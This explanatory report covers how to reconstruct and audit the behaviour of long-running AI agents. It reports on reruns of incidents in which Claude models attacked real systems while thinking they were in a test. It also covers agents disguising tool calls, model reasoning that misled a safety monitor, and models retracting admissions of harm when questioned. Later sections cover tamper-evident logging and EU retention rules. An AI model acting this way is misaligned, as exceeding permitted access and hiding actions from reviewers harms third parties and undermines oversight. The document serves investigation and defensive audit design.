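A newer model is a poor substitute for the original when reconstructing past behaviour. Anthropic reran one turn from a security incident, starting from a point where Claude Mythos 5 had committed to a harmful plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of its reruns, while Claude Opus 5 held back in all of its own. Had Mythos 5 been unavailable, an investigator using Opus 5 might have concluded that the recorded action was almost impossible.

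Systems that update their weights during deployment make this much worse, because the version that acted may have existed for only a few hours. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, so saving a copy every day would take about 51 TB a year. The operator could instead save the original weights and every later update in order. An investigator would then have to apply all the updates up to the day in question before starting the test.

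Outside data changes too. In the incident with the internal research model, the machine it was supposed to attack shut down automatically after 24 hours, so nobody could have rerun the episode against the same target a week later. Replaying recorded tool results avoids this problem only until the rerun departs from the original and the model makes a call that has no result in the log. Anthropic had another Claude model invent the missing results, which allowed longer reruns but made them less faithful. Rerunning only the next output is more reliable because it needs no new tool results.

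### When the server remembers deleted text

A rerun can also differ because the original server held something that the log doesn't contain. As noted earlier, *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that leftover server state changed 25 of 63 decisions. The paper's test shows how such a difference can mislead an investigator.

Zhang and Yang tested an agent that had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient. Earlier, the agent had explored a line of work that mentioned a different recipient, and the application had rejected that work and deleted it from the transcript. They ran the final decision once with the server keeping the numerical values it had computed for the deleted text, and once with the server recomputing its values from the remaining transcript. The model received the same new tokens in both runs.

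Zhang and Yang tested seven open-weight models with three sources for the deleted text, such as a retrieved document, and three levels of forcefulness. In 25 of the 63 cases, the decision changed and the agent sent a document to the wrong recipient. Deleted text that mentioned a recipient without telling the agent to do anything still caused the error in 7 of 21 cases. All 25 errors disappeared when they replaced the recipient's name in the deleted text with neutral words of the same length, so the errors came from the name rather than the length of the stored text.

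Two models failed in all nine of their cases, and three failed in none. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the failures.

An investigator who reran the saved transcript on a fresh server would have seen the agent choose the right recipient in all 25 cases. Nothing in the transcript would have explained the mistake, so the investigator might have blamed chance. The same thing happened when the application used the rollback feature of LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. The feature restored the transcript correctly but left the old values on the server.

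Some servers reuse stored values only for text that is present in the new request, and Zhang and Yang expect those to be safe.

### Evidence from outside the log

Investigators can use files and the records of outside services to confirm what happened without relying on the agent's log. If a coding agent's transcript shows that the tests passed, an investigator can run the tests on the saved files. A bank's records can confirm the amount, time and recipient of a payment. These sources reveal little about what the model had read, but they can expose an error in the transcript.

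Transcripts sometimes need such checks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Redwood Research reports that in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some tool calls as other commands, though only on a small scale.

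Outside organisations may hold useful records they haven't examined. When Anthropic first reported the break-ins from its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, it had been in contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity. Anthropic also acknowledged that it and the company that built the tests could have reviewed their transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

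An affected system can also contain clues about other runs. In one company's system, Claude Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com". "CTF" stands for capture the flag, the type of security exercise Claude was doing, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances created the accounts. An investigator who had only one transcript could use such names to search for the runs that created them.

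### Anthropic's investigation of four incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, shows how much a reconstruction can change after the first reading. In each incident, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real systems while trying to complete the exercise. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

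To establish what happened, Anthropic first had to find the right transcripts. The July search of about 141,000 runs had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

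Even a complete transcript left room for factual mistakes. The September report first stated that a malicious package stayed on a public software repository for about 90 minutes before the repository removed it, and that the internal research model broke into several neighbouring systems. Anthropic later corrected these figures to less than an hour and a single system.

The bigger correction concerned why the models acted. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had treated the real internet as part of the exercise. That judgment relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had decided that Claude's statements were too weak as evidence to support firm conclusions about what it believed.

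One test used the tool results recorded during the incident in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. Researchers showed each result on its own to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

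The researchers then edited the transcript and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Yet it continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, as it did without the extra evidence. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explained its behaviour poorly.

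For Opus 4.7, the same method pointed to a different cause. This model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise:

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
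| A firm instruction from the user that access was prohibited | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large one. Reading the original transcript could not have distinguished these two explanations as clearly.

Reruns also showed that the original record had made the internal research model look safer than it was. In July, Anthropic had noted with cautious optimism that this model, the newest of the three, stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is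 closer to the truth.

These tests are limited because the reruns started from transcripts that already contained the model's earlier harmful actions, which may have encouraged it to continue, and because other models graded most of the results. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, but found only weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

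The investigation is still a favourable case for reconstruction. Anthropic had the transcripts, the models and the staff to run thousands of tests, and every run ended. An investigator of the payment assistant would need the exact context from days 23, 41 and 60, and the model that ran on each day. Anthropic was also investigating itself. It has signed an agreement for METR to conduct an independent inquiry, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts. It has also published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study.

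### Can an agent explain its own actions?

An agent can explain its behaviour in the reasoning it writes while working, if the provider doesn't encrypt that reasoning, or in answers to questions afterwards. Both explanations are evidence of what caused the behaviour, but neither shows the cause directly.

A model's later answers about its actions depend on when and how someone asks. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. Someone who questioned the model only at the end would have received a different account from the one it gave close to the decision.

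The share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged some chance of harm rose from 13% to 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it acknowledged a chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgement in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Follow-up questions can also lead a model to agree to more than its original behaviour supports. In 75% of cases, Opus 4.7 initially answered that it was authorised to access the company's system. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that it had none. The second answer was correct, but it doesn't show that the model considered permission during the attack. In reruns of key moments, it raised ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

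When a question is asked matters especially for a persistent agent. If a firm asks the payment assistant on day 81 why it used the new account, the answer will depend on the memories and summaries the assistant has that day. The firm would learn more by restoring the context from day 60 before asking, though the wording of the question could still affect the answer.

Reasoning written at the time avoids the problem of later questions, but it can be just as misleading. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the incidents. With Mythos 5's reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the repeated claims of a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model eventually wrote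 that it had caused harm. The actions alone raised no flags. A reviewer should therefore examine the actions and tool results first without the agent's explanation and then with it.

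## How can anyone tell that an open-ended log is complete and unaltered?

Anthropic's investigators worked from logs that Anthropic itself had kept. An outsider who receives such a log has to find out first whether anyone has tampered with it. Someone who wanted to hide the payment assistant's £1,850 mistake could do so in four ways:

- alter an entry, for instance by changing an account number in the record of the day-41 merge;
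- delete that entry and leave the ones around it;
- truncate the log by cutting off everything from the payment onwards;
- omit the payment, so that no entry for it ever exists.

If someone outside the firm holds a small piece of evidence, cryptography can expose alteration and deletion very reliably and limit truncation to a short period, but it can't expose events that were never logged.

A tamper-evident log can't stop tampering, but it makes tampering detectable. Crosby and Wallach (2009) describe a design for such a log in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They consider it impractical to prevent people from destroying or changing records in their own custody.

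### Sealing a log that never closes

A finished log needs only one seal. In Sharif's format, the digest in a session's closing record can serve as that seal if the operator gives it to an outside party.

An agent that runs indefinitely never writes a closing record. Sharif calls a session without one "orphaned" and recommends that monitoring software add a substitute after a crash, but this doesn't cover an agent that is still running. The operator could end the session every hour, but the chain linking the records restarts with each session, so someone could delete a whole session without leaving a broken link.

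An August 2026 revision of Sharif's draft, current until 19 February 2027, lets the operator attach a timestamp from an outside authority to any single record, so an operator could seal an endless session at regular intervals.

Amazon already seals open logs this way. Its CloudTrail service records activity in customers' AWS accounts and, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, produces a signed file every hour with a digest of each log file from that hour. Customers receive this file even for an hour with no activity, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, so they can tell a quiet hour from a missing one. Each file also refers to the one before it. If a customer stops logging and later restarts it, the first new file refers to no earlier file, which leaves a visible break.

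### A chain of three entries

Cryptographers call a digest a hash, and the procedure that computes it a hash function. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any text into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result. In a hash chain, the hash $H_i$ of each entry depends on both the entry $x_i$ and the previous hash:

$$H_i = \text{hash}(H_{i-1},\, x_i)$$

A toy hash function shows how this works. The hash starts at 0. For each entry, the function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. For the second entry below, $31 \times 483 + 2208 = 17{,}181$, which leaves a remainder of 232.

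| Entry | Number | Hash | Hash if someone changes 2208 to 3319 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 23: a note stores account 4471 | 4471 | 483 | 483 |
| Day 41: a merge removes account 2208 | 2208 | 232 | 346 |
| Day 60: the assistant pays £1,850 | 1850 | 69 | 612 |

Changing the second entry changes its own hash and every later one. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 346 and 612, finds 232 and 69 stored in the log, and knows that something has changed. Deleting the second entry would turn the last hash into 871. (The toy function is easy to fool, since changing 2208 to 3205 leaves every hash the same. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.)

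But anyone can compute a hash, so whoever changes the second entry can also replace the stored 232 and 69 with 346 and 612, making the chain consistent again. Only someone who noted the original 69 can detect the change. Signatures stop outsiders who don't have the signing key, but not an operator who has it.

Someone who holds the only copy of a log can edit it and then seal it again, so a chain that only the operator holds protects only against people who can change some of the file but not all of it. Developers sometimes overlook this. The description of *halo-record*, an open-source recorder for AI agents, claims that a chain proves nobody edited or reordered the log, even if the operator holds the only copy. When Brian Kuan, who wrote the software, announced it in a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News, a commenter asked why the holder couldn't edit and reseal the log.

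### Removing the newest entries

If someone deletes the payment at the end of the example, the two remaining entries still have correct hashes, 483 and 232, so checking them does not reveal the deletion. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured this weakness in a prototype that records agents' tool calls. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events. A hash chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed them at the last entry. The prototype detected changes at all ten positions when it also stored the hashes in sealed batches.

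These results assume a careless attacker. The chain detected tampering at nine of the ten positions only because the later hashes were unchanged, and an attacker who recomputed them would have escaped detection at all ten. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting truncation after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

Truncation has also been a problem in systemd, software that manages many Linux computers. OSV's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how an attacker could cut a sealed log short and resume sealing without the integrity check showing an error. The developers reportedly deny that this is a security vulnerability. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, examined the same sealing feature, which is meant to protect past entries even if an attacker takes over the whole machine.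 They found several vulnerabilities and traced them to a gap between the cryptographic theory and its use in a larger system.

Numbering the entries lets an auditor detect deletions in the middle of the log, because an auditor who finds entries 1 and 3 knows that 2 is missing. The auditor can't detect deletions at the end this way without knowing how many entries to expect. Writing a "still running" entry every hour, whether or not anything has happened, partly solves this. If it is now 17:00 and the log ends at 14:00, either the agent has failed or someone has removed entries.

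An operator who truncates the log can still add new "still running" entries afterward. To guard against this, the operator can send a checkpoint to an outside party at regular intervals. For a hash chain, the checkpoint needs only the number of entries and the latest hash. In *halo-record*, an outside witness stores these two values and never receives the entries themselves.

Suppose the assistant makes the payment at 15:20 and the firm sends the witness checkpoints on the hour. If someone removes the payment from the log at 15:45, the 16:00 checkpoint will not reveal the removal. If they remove it at 16:10, the witness already has a hash that covers the payment, and no log without the payment will match it. By the time the supplier complained three weeks after the payment, the witness would have received about 504 more checkpoints.

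With hourly checkpoints, an attacker can remove at most an hour of entries undetected. This also depends on someone noticing when a checkpoint doesn't arrive. Kuan expects customers to notice, but Bindschaedler and colleagues list deliberate delay by the operator as a weakness that only an outside monitor can address.

Their prototype sends a checkpoint after a fixed number of events, which suits a busy agent better than a quiet one. With 100 events per checkpoint and one event a second, the exposed period is 100 seconds. An assistant that runs once a week and writes ten entries each time would take ten weeks to reach its first checkpoint. Sending checkpoints at fixed time intervals is therefore safer for an agent whose activity varies.

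### Merkle trees and their two proofs

Checking one old payment against a hash chain can require a great deal of data, because the auditor has to recompute every link between the payment and the checkpoint. A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the tree is

$$H_{12} = \text{hash}(h_1, h_2), \qquad H_{34} = \text{hash}(h_3, h_4), \qquad R_4 = \text{hash}(H_{12}, H_{34})$$

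The last value, $R_4$, is the root, and it changes if any of the four entries changes. The operator deposits the root as the checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that entry 3 is there, the operator provides the entry with $h_4$ and $H_{12}$. The auditor hashes the entry to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $H_{34}$, combines that with $H_{12}$, and compares the result with the root that the witness holds. The auditor never receives the text of the other three entries, which helps if they contain private data.

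Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a billion entries,

$$\log_2(10^9) \approx 29.9$$

so the proof needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Crosby and Wallach compared the two methods on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was present could take 800 MB with a classic hash chain, but only 3 KB with their tree.

A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the agent adds two more entries. With $H_{56} = \text{hash}(h_5, h_6)$, the new root is

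$$R_6 = \text{hash}(R_4, H_{56})$$

A witness who holds $R_4$ needs only $H_{56}$ to check that the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered one of them, hashing $R_4$ with $H_{56}$ would not produce the new root. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

This second proof makes the tree well suited to an open-ended log. Once the witness has checked that $R_6$ extends $R_4$, it can discard $R_4$, so it needs to keep only the latest root, even if the agent runs for ten years.

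An operator might also keep two logs and show one to a customer and the other to a regulator. Each log could pass every test on its own. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' experiments, checking the chain or the tree detected none of ten such forks, but comparing the second log with published roots detected all ten. Auditors therefore need to compare the roots they receive. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the people who submit events immediately pass each new root to auditors, and at least one auditor is assumed to be honest. Crosby and Wallach also warn that tampering with an entry or root will go undiscovered if the operator knows nobody will check it.

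Certificate Transparency put these ideas into practice on the web. It keeps public logs of website certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site. Site owners can search these logs, known as transparency logs, for certificates issued by mistake or fraud. The transparency.dev guide *Transparency Logs* warns developers that it isn't enough to verify that the operator runs the log correctly. Somebody still has to read the entries for signs of harm. The payment assistant's log could contain a fraudulent payment and still pass every cryptographic check for a year.

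### Who writes, holds and checks the log?

Four current proposals for agents combine these methods in different ways: Sharif's draft, *halo-record*, the Agent Flight Recorder, and *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026). The last is a September revision of the delegation draft described earlier.

| Proposal | Who writes the log | Who holds it | Who can check it |
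|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | The agent, or a separate component in more demanding settings | The operator; session digests should go to a separate append-only system | Anyone with the log, plus the public key if it has signatures |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | The user's software, the agent and the outside service, each for its own part | An audit store, preferably independent of the agent; a transparency log registers important records | An auditor with access to the store |
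| Agent Flight Recorder | Software that intercepts the agent's tool calls | The operator keeps the entries; a public blockchain holds the roots | Anyone to whom the operator gives an entry and its proof |
| *halo-record* | Software inside the vendor's agent | The vendor; a witness holds the count and latest hash | Anyone with the log, without a key |

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft divides trust among the most parties. It allows a company to run the agent and its recorder on the same machine, but warns that the two could then collude. It recommends either using an independent recorder or registering records promptly with a transparency log, so that nobody can later deny that a record existed. For the strongest protection, the company would register records with several logs and check that the logs agree. The draft is still an outline and lists most of its formats as future work.

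Sharif also prefers a separate recorder, arguing that it "has no incentive to omit or alter records". This is true if an outside company runs the recorder, but if the same firm runs both the agent and the recorder, the firm's incentives apply to both.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so that two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed on a witness beforehand. The blockchain stores only the roots and the links between them, with no text from the log. At the fees they assume, an hourly checkpoint would cost about $20 a year on a network built on top of Ethereum and about $60,000 a year on Ethereum itself. The recorder adds a median of about 48 microseconds per event.

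Their analysis suggests that many operators don't need the blockchain. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If a company and its auditor can agree on an intermediary in advance, a transparency log or timestamp authority may be simpler and cheaper. They didn't test these alternatives against their prototype. Most businesses that buy an agent sign a contract with its vendor, and the contract could name a witness.

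A checkpoint also can't replace a lost log. If the operator loses the entries or withholds them, the root shows that a log existed but not what was in it. An auditor therefore needs guaranteed access to the entries as well as the checkpoints, and rules on how long the operator must keep them.

### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain or Merkle tree can prove that an entry hasn't changed since the recorder wrote it, but no cryptographic method can prove that the recorder wrote an entry for everything that happened. A till roll has the same limit. If a cashier takes cash without ringing up the sale, every printed line is still genuine and the numbers have no gaps, because the till never assigned a number to the missing sale. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because of this limit.

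The *halo-record* description is less careful. It notes that an operator could "never write a record at all", but then offers the witness as the way to prove completeness. The witness receives a count and a hash, which can show that nobody removed an entry after a checkpoint, but not that the operator recorded every event in the first place.

An entry can also be false when it is written. A hash chain would have preserved the disguised tool calls from the Hugging Face intrusion unchanged.

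Three methods partly protect against omission. One is to place the recorder at a point that every action has to pass through, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. If only the gateway holds the password for the firm's bank account, the assistant has to make payments through the gateway. Kuan rejected this approach for *halo-record* because a gateway misses what happens in the agent's own code, such as reading a database or writing a file. A recorder inside the agent's program can capture more, but the agent or a malicious tool might interfere with it.

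Sharif's revision also requires the recorder in high-risk systems to log an approval before any action that moves money or changes outside data, and the result afterwards. An auditor who found an approval with no matching result would know that the agent had crashed or that someone had interfered between the two entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can issue a signed statement of what code it is running. An auditor could then check that the gateway ran the published code without relying on the operator's word. They leave this for future work and note that an attacker who obtained the hardware's signing key could still fake the statement.

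A second partial answer is to keep the log where the agent can't write to it. Operating systems commonly protect logs, and can let programs add lines to a log file without letting them change old ones. Yet *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that most agents write to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), an IETF draft that expired on 27 November, the log's operator signs every entry with a key that the agent doesn't have, so the agent can't forge entries.

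These measures protect the log from the agent but not from the company that runs it. Shah and Kathrotia say their transfer records are not meant to withstand an operator who can rewrite the store.

The third partial answer is to compare the log with another party's records. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, an outside service records each request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. If the bank's records include a payment on day 60 that the assistant's log lacks, the firm knows its log is incomplete. The firm can't edit the bank's records, and the bank has its own reasons to keep them accurate.

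Comparing two logs can even give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose a harness and a network gateway log uploads independently. They share 950 uploads, while 10 appear only in the harness log and 30 only in the gateway log. The expected number missing from both is

$$\frac{10 \times 30}{950} \approx 0.3$$

The estimate is reliable only if the two recorders are independent. If an agent finds a route that avoids both, or if one administrator can switch both off, the true number could be much higher.

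Comparison also requires the other party to have records and share them. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to keep records, or collusion among all the parties. In *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article on the software, Kuan notes that the intruding agent took about 17,600 actions over five days at Hugging Face, and that Hugging Face reported retrieving only some of the agent's logs.

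### Who should hold the log?

Sceptics of these systems argue that an operator who controls the recorder can switch it off for an afternoon, exclude certain tools or run a second agent without one. The commenter who questioned *halo-record* added that a vendor could do the agreed work with a flawless log and separately copy the customer's data. Hash chains and checkpoints make it harder to change the log after the operator learns which events look bad, but an operator who plans to deceive can still leave those events out from the start.

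*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to use, responsible for protecting its logs and making them tamper-evident. This is practical because the deployer controls the agent's surroundings, but the deployer may later want to hide something. A reasonable compromise is for the deployer to keep the log text, which may be confidential, and for somebody with different interests to keep the checkpoints.

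The customer is often a good witness. A customer whose data is at risk has a reason to notice when checkpoints stop arriving, and can require them in the contract. At about 40 bytes each, a year of hourly checkpoints would total only 350 kB. Kuan believes vendors will agree to provide them because doing so helps win sales, though he describes current users as mostly engineers and security researchers trying out the software. Another draft submitted to the IETF goes further by treating the keeper of the log as untrusted and requiring an independent witness to countersign its checkpoints. The witness publishes the countersignatures where the keeper can't remove them.

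The firm with the payment assistant is both the operator and the victim, so it needs a different witness. It could keep the log on a system that the assistant can't write to, send an hourly checkpoint to its outside accountants, and have them compare the log with the bank's statement each month. The accountants would then discover any payment that someone had deleted from the log or that the recorder had missed. But they would have no outside record to compare with the entry for the day-41 merge, because that change took place entirely inside the firm's own memory store. If the recorder missed the merge, the accountants would have no way to discover the omission.

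## How long must records be kept, and when must they be deleted?

Every operator needs a retention period, which is how long it keeps a record before deleting it. Record-keeping rules set minimum periods, while privacy law requires operators to delete personal data they no longer need. Both kinds of rule are usually based on the assumption that records become less useful with age. But an agent with persistent memory may act on something it stored long ago, and the record from that time may be the only explanation of the action.

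### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and border control, and safety components of products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Commission's draft guidance from May, which covers only how to classify systems as high-risk. Guidance on what their operators must do is to follow. An assistant that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, in which case these rules wouldn't stop the firm from deleting its log after a week.

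Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. "Lifetime" refers to how long the system must be able to record events, not how long anyone must keep the records.

Two other articles cover retention. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. In both cases the duty covers only logs under their control, and other laws, "in particular" data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions that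 are already required to keep records include the logs in them.

Neither article specifies when the six months begin. The most natural reading is that they run separately for each entry, so a system that never stops would have a rolling log of its last six months. If they began only when a period of use ended, an operator could never delete any log entries from a system that stayed on.

These duties do not apply yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The rules will apply to systems already on the market or in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

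This exemption could let a persistent agent run for years without any duty to keep its logs. Suppose a company puts a hiring agent into service in November 2027 and never updates its code, but the agent adds to its memory every day. By 2030 it might rank candidates quite differently. The exemption could still apply, because it is open to argument whether accumulated memory counts as a change in "design".

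The amending law also partly makes up for the short minimum retention period by letting the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order an operator under its supervision to retain all the data and documents needed to check compliance. The AI Office can fine an operator that disobeys, but an order can't recover what the operator has already deleted. The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it stops. An operator that keeps logs for only the minimum period would no longer have the evidence of a one-day infringement for the last 90% of that time.

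### What counts as "each use" of a system that is always on?

Article 12 comes closest to requiring session records in its rules for remote biometric identification (identifying people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database). Logs of these systems must include the start and end of "each use", as well as the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

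The Act doesn't define "use", so what follows is interpretation. Suppose a police force runs face recognition at a railway station for 30 days, in support of two investigations. The software restarts three times and compares 200,000 faces a day:

| Possible meaning of one use | Uses in 30 days | What the start and end times would show |
|---|---|---|
| An unbroken period of operation | 4 | When the system was on |
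| An investigation | 2 | How long each case relied on it |
| A single comparison | 6 million | When the system checked each face |

CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging, defines "operational use" as a "continuous period during which the system is active and performing biometric identification". Under this definition, a camera that ran all year would have a single use, with one start time and no end time until someone switched it off. However, if nobody walks past between two and four in the morning, the system is active but arguably not identifying anyone, so one use might end and another begin every night.

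Article 26 suggests that a "use" is a single investigation. Its rules for searching recorded footage limit "each use" to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific criminal offence, and require the police to document each use in the relevant file. Those rules don't cover live cameras, but it would be odd if "use" meant one criminal case in Article 26 and a year of uninterrupted operation in Article 12.

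Counting single comparisons is the least plausible reading, because it would require a log entry for every passer-by. Article 12 requires operators to log input data only when a search leads to a match. This keeps most people's faces out of the log, but it also means an auditor can examine false matches and has no images to check for missed ones.

The police force could satisfy the first two readings by recording every period of operation and attaching a case number to each match. It could also close the record at midnight and open a new one, so that every use had an end. But that end, like a web timeout, would depend on the operator's clock, not on anything the system did.

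### The unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. When the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers.

ISO/IEC 24970 is the general standard for logging, and prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had reached enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote.

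There is no sign that either has been published since. StandICT.eu's directory entry *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still described ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft in September 2026, and the German standards body DIN still listed it as a project in mid-November. Catalogue entries give publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European version of the ISO/IEC standard.

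The dates could move earlier. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, agreed to let some key draft standards for the AI Act be published directly after a successful enquiry, without a further formal vote. Digital Policy Alert reports that a related standard, EN 18286 on quality management, already took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its compliance work rather than logging, so a company designing a log still has no official standard to rely on.

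The draft of prEN 18229-1 goes further than the Act's six months. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must plan to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. That is the right principle for a persistent agent because it ties the retention period to how long problems take to surface. But CEN defines harm narrowly, as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, so a misdirected payment of £1,850 would count only if it led to one of these.

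According to the draft, logs under Article 12 should also let an authority or provider verify that the system was working as the approved version should, and within its intended purpose. This is a modest aim for traceability, because an agent could meet it while acting on a memory whose source nobody can find.

### A memory that outlives its source

Suppose a high-risk agent's deployer keeps every log for exactly six months. In January the agent reads an email and writes a memory from it:

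| Date | Event | What an auditor could find that day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | The agent reads an email and stores a fact from it | The email, the memory and the link between them |
| 15 July | The deployer deletes the January log | The memory only |
| 10 September | The agent acts on the memory | The action and the text of the memory, but no source |
| 1 October | Someone complains about the action | The same as on 10 September |

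The September log is new and complete, and the deployer has met the six-month minimum throughout. An auditor still can't tell whether the memory came from a reliable person, a fraudster or a misreading by the model.

A log must be kept from the first relevant event until someone investigates. In this case, 238 days passed between the memory and the action, and another 21 before the complaint, so the log was needed for 259 days. The deployer kept the January log for 181 days.

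How often this happens depends on how old memories are when agents use them, and nobody seems to have published figures. As an illustration, suppose these ages follow an exponential distribution with an average of $\tau$, meaning that recent memories get the most use but a few old ones stay in service for a long time. If the investigation is immediate and the retention period is $R$, the share of uses that an auditor can trace is

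$$1 - e^{-R/\tau}$$

If the average age is three months, a six-month log covers 86% of uses. If the average is one year, the same log covers only 39%, and covering 95% would take a three-year log.

Consolidation makes the problem harder to notice. If a clean-up job merges the January memory with another one in June, the merge gets its own log entry, which is kept until December. In September the auditor would find an intact record of where the memory came from, but the January entry it points to would be gone.

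### Should sources last as long as the memories they produced?

Shah and Kathrotia, who designed the transfer records described earlier, propose that for as long as a persistent memory exists, the harness keep any part of a session's history whose content went into it. The harness could delete everything else on the normal schedule.

Storage is not a serious obstacle for text. An agent that writes five memories a day, each from a 2 kB source, would add less than 4 MB a year. The paper describes the proposal in one sentence, and its tests used short constructed runs, so there is no evidence yet of how the proposal works over months.

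As written, the rule also ends too early. If the agent acts on the memory on 10 September and a clean-up job deletes the memory on the 12th, the deployer may delete the source that day, nearly three weeks before the complaint. The source should outlast the memory by at least the retention period for actions. If $T_m$ is the date on which the last memory derived from the source disappears, the earliest safe deletion date is

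$$T_{\text{source}} = T_m + R$$

With a six-month period, the January email would then last until the following March.

A larger difficulty is that some memories never disappear. Suppose an agent keeps a profile of each customer and rewrites it every week from the previous version and one new email. Because each version derives from the one before, after ten years the deployer would be holding about 520 emails to support a single page of text. The source of one useful line may also be a long message full of unrelated personal details. A rule meant to keep a small part of the log could gradually expand to cover most of it.

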